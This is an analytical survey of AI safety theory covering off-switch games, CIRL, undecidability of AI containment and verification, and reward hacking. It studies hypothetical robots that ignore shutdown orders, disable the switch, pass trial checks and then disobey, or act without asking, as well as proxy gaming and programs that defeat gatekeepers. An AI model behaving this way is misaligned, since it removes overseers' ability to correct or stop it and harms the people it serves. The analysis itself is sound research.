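Here π′(U) is how quickly the operator's chance of saying yes rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis beyond normal distributions and this one pattern of mistakes. They found that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

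Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful, because a robot that has no idea what the operator wants can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### A fault in the robot

People want an off switch mainly in case something has gone wrong with the machine. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) adds such a fault to the model. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a person knows the goal, and a robot has to learn it from her behaviour while helping her achieve it.

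Carey's robot has a formula for the person's reward and is unsure of one number in it, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky plan is really worth 2 − 52θ to her and a safe plan is worth 1. But one time in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky plan, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
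| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and treats the person's orders as evidence about it. But it prefers the risky plan whether θ is 0 or 1, so no information about θ would change its choice. If she orders it to stop, it attributes the order to one of her rare mistakes. The disastrous combination happens 5% of the time and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in the remaining cases, so she would do better without the robot.

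Giving the robot the option of shutting down doesn't help, because the robot decides whether to take it, but programming it to obey every shutdown order does. The person can then ask for the safe plan and order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. This gives her 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the situations where the order works, it takes that route and the problem returns. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then the working robot shut down too. Armstrong's utility indifference succeeded when the detour made the robot worse off and failed when the detour brought a small benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

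None of this contradicts Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the robot considers the right possible rewards and gives them the right probabilities. The theorem supports the claim that a robot will let people switch it off if it correctly judges how uncertain it should be. Many people who worry about shutdown are thinking of a robot that misjudges this, so the theorem's assumptions exclude what they see as the main danger.

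Hadfield-Menell found that a less extreme fault than a sign error can also cause trouble. In work with Smitha Milli that he described on the AXRP podcast, a person repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot can obey or follow its own estimate of what she wants. Following its own estimate works better than obeying if the robot's model includes everything she cares about. Irrelevant features in the model do little harm because the robot learns to ignore them. But if the model leaves out enough of what matters to her, the robot can disobey in the first round, and it never really recovers.

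Milli and colleagues suggested a check in which the robot obeys for a fixed period, then uses its own judgement only if its model predicted the human's orders well. Carey describes a robot that passes this check and still goes wrong. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, but it predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period. Once it acts for itself, it always performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot then disobeys shutdown orders even though it passed the check. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. He thinks researchers could probably describe such a system within CIRL.

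### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

In the original game, the operator knows everything she needs to. But a powerful AI system might compute faster and have more sensors than the people supervising it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation and keeps the rest of the game as favourable as possible. The person is rational, the robot has no faults, and both want the same thing.

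In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
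| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two of them do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4 and modern code contributes 5/4, for an average payoff of 1.75. So even a perfectly cooperative assistant paired with a perfectly rational person does best by sometimes acting without asking.

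Garber and colleagues also prove a more general version of the original result. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, it can always defer without loss, even if neither of them knows everything. If her observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, it never needs to ask her. We might then expect that giving her more information would make it ask more often, but this isn't always true. In a variant with three versions and two types of code, the payoffs are:

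| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, it should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, so she can refuse version 1.0 and accept the other two. This avoids only the case that loses 5, and the average payoff is 4/3. If the assistant always asked, the average would be 7/6.

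An obvious remedy is to let the assistant explain itself. In the first example, if the assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" before asking, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. The remedy is less reliable when the assistant knows more than it can convey. For any number of available messages, Garber and colleagues can construct a game where adding one more turns an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. They leave open how often such games resemble real situations.

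Calling this a failure seems odd, because the assistant skips the question only when that is better for the person. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't always the one she would want. That is fair, but it brings back Carey's problem. Skipping the question is harmless if the payoffs are right, but it takes away the person's chance to object if they are wrong.

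### Listening is not the same as obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the theorem's assumptions about reasoning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. I. J. Good's 1967 version assumes the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence.

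Neth doubts that AI systems will meet either condition. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard, so a real machine can at best approximate it, and a machine that thinks it might update wrongly can sometimes rationally refuse free information. Designers might also want a machine that pays special attention to worst cases, and such a machine sometimes avoids evidence because the evidence could be misleading.

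These points weaken Good's theorem more than they weaken the game. In the four-step proof, the robot never updates anything, because the operator's decision takes effect automatically. Waiting also does at least as well as the alternatives for every possible value of U, so a robot that cares mostly about the worst case has no reason to avoid it. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that aversion to information becomes a reason not to defer when the robot can decide again after hearing the operator's answer.

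His other objection does apply to the game. It builds on Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable, because she says yes nine times out of ten and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

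Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a robot may bypass a person who makes mistakes, so the calculation is not surprising. Neth adds that this possibility of error weakens the game's original appeal, which was that designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want because the robot would ask. If people's answers can mislead the robot, whether it asks depends on the probabilities it starts with, and those are presumably just as hard for designers to get right.

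Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. So Alice can't stop the booking, even though Rob satisfies all of Good's assumptions and never turns down information.

Neth argues that even if such cases are rare, one could be enough when the action is irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan that fixes the climate but turns the sky permanently orange. He also sees no good reason to expect such cases to be rare, since people often misstate their preferences. More generally, he thinks that strong assumptions allow interesting proofs about agents that may never exist, and that weakening the assumptions to cover more agents leaves very little that can be proved about them.

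### What the game was for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms. They compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for many more complicated situations, and they leave repeated interactions and faulty models to future work. They also point out that the operator's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could instead disable the switch and look up the boxes in the stock records, doing so would be worth 6, the same as asking a perfect operator. Asking an operator who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5.08, so the robot would rather disable the switch and check the records.

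The reassuring answer also assumes that asking the operator doesn't reduce utility. In the aisle example, the robot would stop asking even a perfect operator if the delay reduced utility by more than 3.2. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption.

Hadfield-Menell defends the models by saying they were never meant to be realistic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he calls CIRL "not an accurate model of the world". He describes it as a related problem on which researchers can make progress, and which may yield insights that transfer to the real one. He told AXRP that such games are primarily an analytical tool, and that designing current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself.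 One obstacle he saw was that existing methods couldn't track uncertainty well enough. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues mention another in *AssistanceZero*: larger games of this kind require an accurate model of how people behave.

The off-switch game works well as an analytical tool. It shows that a machine has a reason to accept oversight when it is unsure how good its plan is and can learn something about that from the person's decision. Carey, Garber and Neth all construct their counterexamples by weakening the link between the person's decision and what the machine is trying to find out, which suggests that the game identifies the right mechanism.

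Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that appropriate uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs", and they expect their core insights to hold outside the model. According to Neth, Russell considers the result an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". The claim about safer designs is plausible if it means that, other things being equal, an unsure machine has more reason to ask. The word "provably" is harder to defend when an error rate of 1.2% is enough to stop Rob from asking.

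The robot's reason to defer may also weaken as it learns. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that a robot that had learned everything it could from people's behaviour would be back in the situation Soares and colleagues described, with no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell replied that people's preferences can change, and that a robot that had truly resolved its uncertainty wouldn't need an off switch. The second reply assumes the robot has learned the right thing, which an operator trying to switch it off presumably doubts.

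A robot may also never become certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is best under two different goals, seeing even a nearly perfect person take it leaves the robot unsure which goal she has. But if her behaviour can't settle the robot's doubt, that doubt gives it no reason to wait for her. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that many of these results suggest it is probably a mistake to build systems whose behaviour approaches a fully rational policy.

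## Proofs that containing or verifying AI is undecidable

An off switch is useful only if people know when to press it. It would be better to find out before running a system whether it will do harm. Many people worry that nobody could do this for a superintelligent system, which might pass every test and then do something terrible that its developers had not foreseen.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues turned this worry into a question about computer programs. They assume a best case, in which people can state exactly what counts as harm and reliably block it. They conclude that even then, no algorithm could guarantee that a superintelligent machine will stay contained.

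### From halting to harm

In their model, a superintelligent machine is a program R that receives information D about the world and acts on the world. To contain it, people need a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm anyone. A second procedure, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm reports yes and allows it otherwise.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the result, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

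Alfonseca and colleagues reduce this problem to the problem of predicting harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Let T run in isolation, so that it can't hurt anyone by itself.
2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something that harms people.
3. If T finishes, HaltHarm does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. A procedure that could always predict harm would therefore also tell us whether T finishes.
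5. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so no procedure can always predict harm.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of such a program. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The program will leave the safe closed forever if the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved it, and searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no counterexample. A reader could understand every line of the program without knowing whether it is safe.

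### Printing the letter e

The same proof works if we replace the harmful step with an instruction to print the letter e and make sure that T can't print anything while it runs in isolation. It then shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter e. The programs must be able to run other programs and must have no time limit, but they don't have to be intelligent or have goals.

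Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers all such cases at once. Take any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written, and suppose that some programs have the property and others lack it. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof is nearly the same as before. Suppose a program that runs forever without any output lacks the property, and choose another program that has it. Build a third program that first runs T on I and then behaves like the chosen one. It has the property exactly when T finishes. (If the silent program has the property, choose one that lacks it.)

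Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by this theorem, we may not even be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived. But their other examples of undecidable problems include the "password checker problem", deciding whether a program accepts exactly one input. Programmers still write password checkers and know that they work.

### The developer gets to choose

One objection is that the theorem is about all programs, while a developer only has to understand the one they build. This is mostly right, but considering only one program isn't always enough, because that program can receive many inputs. HaltHarm is a single program, and nobody can predict its behaviour for every T and I. A developer avoids the problem only by choosing a program whose harmful actions don't depend on the result of an arbitrary computation.

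Alfonseca and colleagues assume that this choice isn't available. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computation, and that its programming language has at least one operation that harms people. These two assumptions aren't enough for their conclusion, because a program could simulate any computation and never use the harmful operation, whatever the result. Undecidability also requires that the machine would do harm when the simulation finishes, which is close to what we wanted to find out.

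A checker can also return "don't know". Pérez-Acle mentions the verifier for Linux kernel extensions, which admits only programs it can prove safe. It also rejects some safe programs, but their developers can rewrite them. A checker of this kind would reject the Goldbach program, but little would be lost.

Whether a program will open a safe becomes decidable if we set a time limit. We can find out if it will open the safe within a million steps by running it for that many steps where there is no real safe to open.

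Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling, but reply that this "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that superintelligent machines would use Turing-complete languages, which can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as input. We would want these machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which they think are too big for the restrictions that verification needs.

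The point about languages is weak, because a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to check in any language. The point about tasks is much better, since a system that could handle an epidemic might well be too complicated for anyone to verify. But this is a bridge premise about which programs are useful, and the theorem doesn't support it. If the premise is true, we have a reason to worry even without the halting problem.

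The paper also concedes that we use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. It expresses doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence, but says computability theory can't settle the matter.

### Building in the guarantee

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the same mathematics but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They assume a "judge" function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns whether the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system will always satisfy the judge. But developers can construct infinitely many systems that provably do, by starting with components that provably satisfy the judge and combining them in ways that provably preserve this property. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers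 should build alignment into the architecture rather than try to add it afterwards to an arbitrary model.

Melo and colleagues pay particular attention to halting. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If its input has L bits, we could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. This is hopeless in practice, because even 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. They therefore suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. They also warn that putting the network in a loop, as developers do when they build an agent, can remove the guarantee of halting. To restore it, they propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

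If a program always halts, its other properties are decidable when there are finitely many possible inputs, as with their fixed-size networks. They sometimes write as if halting were enough in general, but Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample for unlimited inputs. In it, a program answers 1 on input n if another program, T, finishes within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The first program always halts, but it answers 0 on every input exactly when T never halts, so deciding whether it does would solve the halting problem.

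The larger difficulty is defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical problem and leave aside. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody could define harm completely. The proof sketch is unconvincing because it assumes that a specification can't contain all the information about anything external to it, which is nearly the conclusion. But Young's example of a hospital that must choose between one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries shows how hard it would be to judge harm.

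This vagueness is a bigger problem for a filter than for the impossibility proof. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues needs only one clearly harmful act, so it holds despite any disagreement about triage. A filter has to get the difficult cases right as well. If it is supervising a superintelligent system, it may also have to predict the consequences of a plan that no person understands. The architecture can guarantee that every output has the judge's approval, but how reassuring that is depends on how reliable the judge is.

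### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to rule out ways around the undecidability results. His main theorem is that no procedure for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems can be at once infallible, complete (able to certify every safe system) and tractable (able to run in a reasonable time).

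For systems with unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For finite systems, which Melo and colleagues rely on to avoid undecidability, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a complete run of a computer in a single logical sentence, which is true in some finite structure exactly when the computer halts. From this he infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

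He grants that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed configuration, although in the worst case it would take far too long. He demands more because a system that modifies itself could end up in any configuration. This is a fair point about a system with no limits on how it changes, but a developer can impose limits. He acknowledges that the theorem about self-modification may not apply if the system is restricted to a small set of changes.

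The theorem represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status the same. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. The theorem's stated corollary is that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after its next update.

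The corollary doesn't follow, and his own example of an update rule is a counterexample. In that example, a system counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and an update deletes its answers to all inputs except one. If we know the system is safe now, we also know the update will make it unsafe. The only undecidable question is whether the system was safe to begin with, which the corollary assumes we know.

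A weaker claim is true. For some update rules, no predictor can always tell whether the new version will answer. Suppose the new version must finish running a program chosen by the old version before it can answer anything. Then predicting whether it will answer means solving the halting problem, even if the old version always answered. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid such rules, but the theorem doesn't show that every system capable of improving itself must use one.

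Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having AI systems supervise one another would not help. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks would see only part of that system's behaviour, while one that was strong enough would need a supervisor of its own. The first half of this dilemma assumes that a supervisor can check a system only by trying out inputs, but it can also read the code. If a program contains no instruction that opens the safe, and no way to acquire one, we know without running it that it won't open the safe on any input. The second half assumes that the supervisor also rewrites itself, which we don't have to allow.

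Gumbau Mezquita's argument about testing is stronger. If a checker tries a finite list of inputs and approves any system that behaves well on them, some system will behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. This fairly elementary observation is close to the original worry, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a system. He accepts that whether a deployed system ever passes the tests and then behaves badly on other inputs is an empirical question.

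### When the AI writes the program

Pérez-Acle makes a more important change to the model. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The developer no longer chooses the program, so the first part of the objection to Alfonseca and colleagues is much weaker. An assistant trying to cause harm could search for the programs that are hardest for the gatekeeper to judge.

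The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each ruling needs a certificate, a piece of finite evidence that a machine can check. The gatekeeper may search for a certificate for as long as it likes. Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence could confirm every violation of a rule, and whether it could confirm every case of compliance:

| Rule | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
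|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos you receive | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, but it can take about T steps |

A record of a program's run so far can prove that it has opened a safe, but not that it never will. A breach of confidentiality is harder to prove, because if the program publishes a line after reading one memo and nothing after reading another, the second run may just be slow. Pérez-Acle proves a general version of this: finite evidence can confirm membership for every program in a category only if each one does something visible that settles the matter, whatever it does later, and an algorithm can list the records that count as proof. So "file a signed statement before acting" is a better rule to certify than "never open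 the safe".

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the program searches forever and the safe stays closed. The program is roughly as long as the rulebook's checking procedure plus a constant.

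A similar argument applies when programs have a time limit. A program can get the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite, so any verdict that arrives early enough is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore sometimes spend nearly as long checking a program as the program is allowed to run. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs of this kind. Only the one that simulated the program for the whole period was right every time, and one that simulated it for half the period was always wrong.

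Ordinary programs are much easier to check for safety. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a 128-step test missed none. Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as adversarial rather than typical.

Pérez-Acle's results improve on the containment theorem by covering gatekeepers that can answer "don't know", but they don't show that such gatekeepers fail. If a gatekeeper's rules are sound and it refuses every program it can't certify, no forbidden program gets through, however clever the assistant is. The assistant can write programs that are impossible to certify, but those programs won't run. The gatekeeper also blocks some safe programs, though the ones in the examples are puzzles that nobody needs. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper can succeed exactly when there is a checkable list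 that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Whether useful AI can work from such a list depends on the task.

His model also leaves out much of what people fear about AI. The forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm", and a gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox to see whether the event occurs. A system that negotiates with people or runs a laboratory does harm through its effects on the outside world, and no sandbox contains a copy of that world. This is a serious obstacle to checking AI in advance, but it comes from our ignorance of the world and would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

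### Approving an AI's changes to itself

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects an AI system's proposed changes to itself. It proves that no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and rejecting everything else. The proof constructs a proposal that runs the gate on itself, and is then good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The main theorems have been formalized in the proof assistant Lean, which leaves little room to doubt the mathematics. Moser, Frolov and colleagues say that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and that it doesn't rule out useful gates in restricted settings.

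Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of impossibility theorems and classed both uncontainability and unverifiability as consequences of Rice's theorem. They concluded that such results rule out 100% guarantees of safety but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. This is a common response to impossibility theorems, but Moser and colleagues show that it can't mean a gate that tosses coins and is right at least two thirds of the time about every proposal. An ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and take the majority answer, which would give us the perfect gate that can't exist. A probabilistic guarantee therefore has to be about the proposals that are likely to come up. The claim about 100% guarantees needs qualifying too, since Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular program meets its specification.

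If running time and the number of proposals are limited, a perfect gate is possible, but only for the score it measures within those limits. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count on a timed test. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate correctly accepted every update by its own measure, because each one raised the test score. This example requires only a test with a time limit, not a paradox or a hostile AI, so it is probably more relevant to current practice than the impossibility theorem in the same paper.

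### What would carry the worry

The worry behind these theorems is roughly that, for AI systems powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence, no practical check will reliably tell the harmful ones from the safe ones. None of the theorems establishes this, because each shows that at least one program, update or configuration defeats a supposedly perfect checker, but not that useful systems resemble that case.

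A theorem that did support the claim would have to start from what the system can do. It might show, for example, that any system able to manage an epidemic belongs to a class for which every practical checker either approves a substantial share of the harmful systems or rejects nearly all the useful ones. Those would have to be shares of the systems that training is likely to produce, or of the systems that a hostile AI could find and get past a cautious gatekeeper. The theorem would also need a definition of harm that includes effects on the world, and a reason why people couldn't make up for a poor check by monitoring the system and stopping it in time.

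*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) addresses a question closer to this form. It describes a safety gate by two probabilities at each step: the chance of accepting an unsafe change and the chance of accepting a beneficial one. Over an unlimited number of steps, the first set of chances must add up to a finite total, while the second must grow without limit so that the gate doesn't become so strict that improvement stops. A gate that always has a 1% chance of accepting an unsafe change fails because the total grows without limit. If the chance falls from 1/100 to 1/400 to 1/900 and so on, the total stays below 2%. Whether a real gate could meet both conditions depends on how well it can tell safe changes from unsafe ones, which people can at least try to measure.

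## A definition of reward hacking that was too strict, and its replacement

Under the undecidability theorems, a checker fails if it makes a single mistake. The first formal definition of reward hacking was just as strict, but researchers later replaced it.

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they reward a proxy, something that usually goes along with what they want. The worry is that a system trained on the proxy will score well while doing badly at what people want. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers have also reported reward hacking in recent leading models, in the documents published with them.

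### One bad comparison is enough

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns, or expected total rewards, under the two functions. If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

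The definition was so strict because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through, and behaviour sometimes changes suddenly as training improves. An unhackable proxy would be safe whatever route the training took.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

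The proxy becomes hackable when the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, for a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The first policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

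The reason is geometric. As in Turner and colleagues' work, a policy's return is the sum of its visits weighted by the rewards, though here the visits are to state-action pairs rather than states. The return is therefore linear in the visits, and for each reward function it rises most steeply in one direction. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some small step increases the return on one and decreases it on the other. For the cleaning robot, that could be slightly less time on the bedroom and slightly more on the kitchen. A policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly in any direction, so such a step is always available. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't rule this out, because these sets also allow such steps.

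A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, leaves gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such a set, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually rotates the true reward until it would reverse some comparison. Just before the first reversal, two policies that the true reward ranked differently must tie, and the reward function at that tie contradicts none of the original rankings.

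*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this result. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line, rotating the reward makes all the policies tie at once and then reverses their ranking, so no useful proxy appears along the way. The correction excludes this case, and the main conclusion still holds.

### A loss of 0.1 and a loss of 1,010

Suppose training raises a system's proxy return from 1 to 2. Here are two things that might happen to the true return:

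| | Proxy return | True return, first case | True return, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| After | 2 | 9.9 | −1000 |

The definition treats these cases alike, though people fear only the second. The impossibility theorem depends on counting losses like the first. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and 0.9 for the kitchen. This proxy is hackable, but any change in the true return equals the change in the proxy return plus a tenth of the change in kitchen cleaning. A policy with a higher proxy return can therefore never lower the true return by more than a tenth of the value of one clean room.

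Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, this proxy would not count as hackable. They also note that the definition covers policies that training is very unlikely to find. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy doesn't reward solving climate change, but the robot won't find a way to do that while learning to wash dishes.

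They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first half of that claim, but the second half needs the bridge premise that optimizing a hackable proxy is dangerous, which the kitchen example shows is not always true. They do warn readers against drawing strong conclusions, and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

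### Doing worse than before

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose a proxy. In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The designer wants shorter commutes and rewards average speed, which is reasonable because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But cars trained on average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

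Their definition has two parts, both of which use a reference policy (they call it a base policy), such as ordinary human driving:

- A reward function counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits.
- The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

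The first part excludes reward functions that were never sensible, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. Under the second, a mediocre result isn't reward hacking if it is at least as good as what the reference policy would have achieved.

Under the new definition, whether the two cases in the table count as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. If its true return is 5, the fall to −1000 is reward hacking and the fall to 9.9 isn't. If the reference policy is the one that earned 10, both are. So the new definition shows whether designers would have done better not to optimize the proxy at all, which is something they care about. Like the old definition, it doesn't measure the size of a loss.

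The change also made positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable. Under the old definition, over all stochastic policies, a non-constant proxy would have counted as unhackable only if it ranked every policy correctly.

### A price on unfamiliar behaviour

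Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy π improves the true return:

[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

Here R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and the two σ's are their standard deviations under the reference policy. J is now the average reward per step, with later steps weighted less. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the states and actions the new policy visits differ from those the reference policy visits. To calculate it, we divide the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair by the reference policy's share, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

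The true return therefore improves if the proxy gain outweighs a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, and a stronger correlation makes the penalty smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training on the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²).

Suppose our warehouse robot can pack boxes carefully, stand idle or throw boxes into the truck. The proxy reward is the number of boxes moved, which is 1, 0 and 2 for these activities. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −3, because thrown boxes break. Under the reference policy, the robot packs 50% of the time, idles 49% and throws 1%. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is then 0.62, and λ is about 0.41.

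| Policy | Time spent throwing | Proxy return | Proxy return minus penalty | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Best for the proxy alone | 100% | 2 | −2.05 | −3 |
| Best with the penalty | 4.4% | 1.04 | **0.63** | 0.82 |

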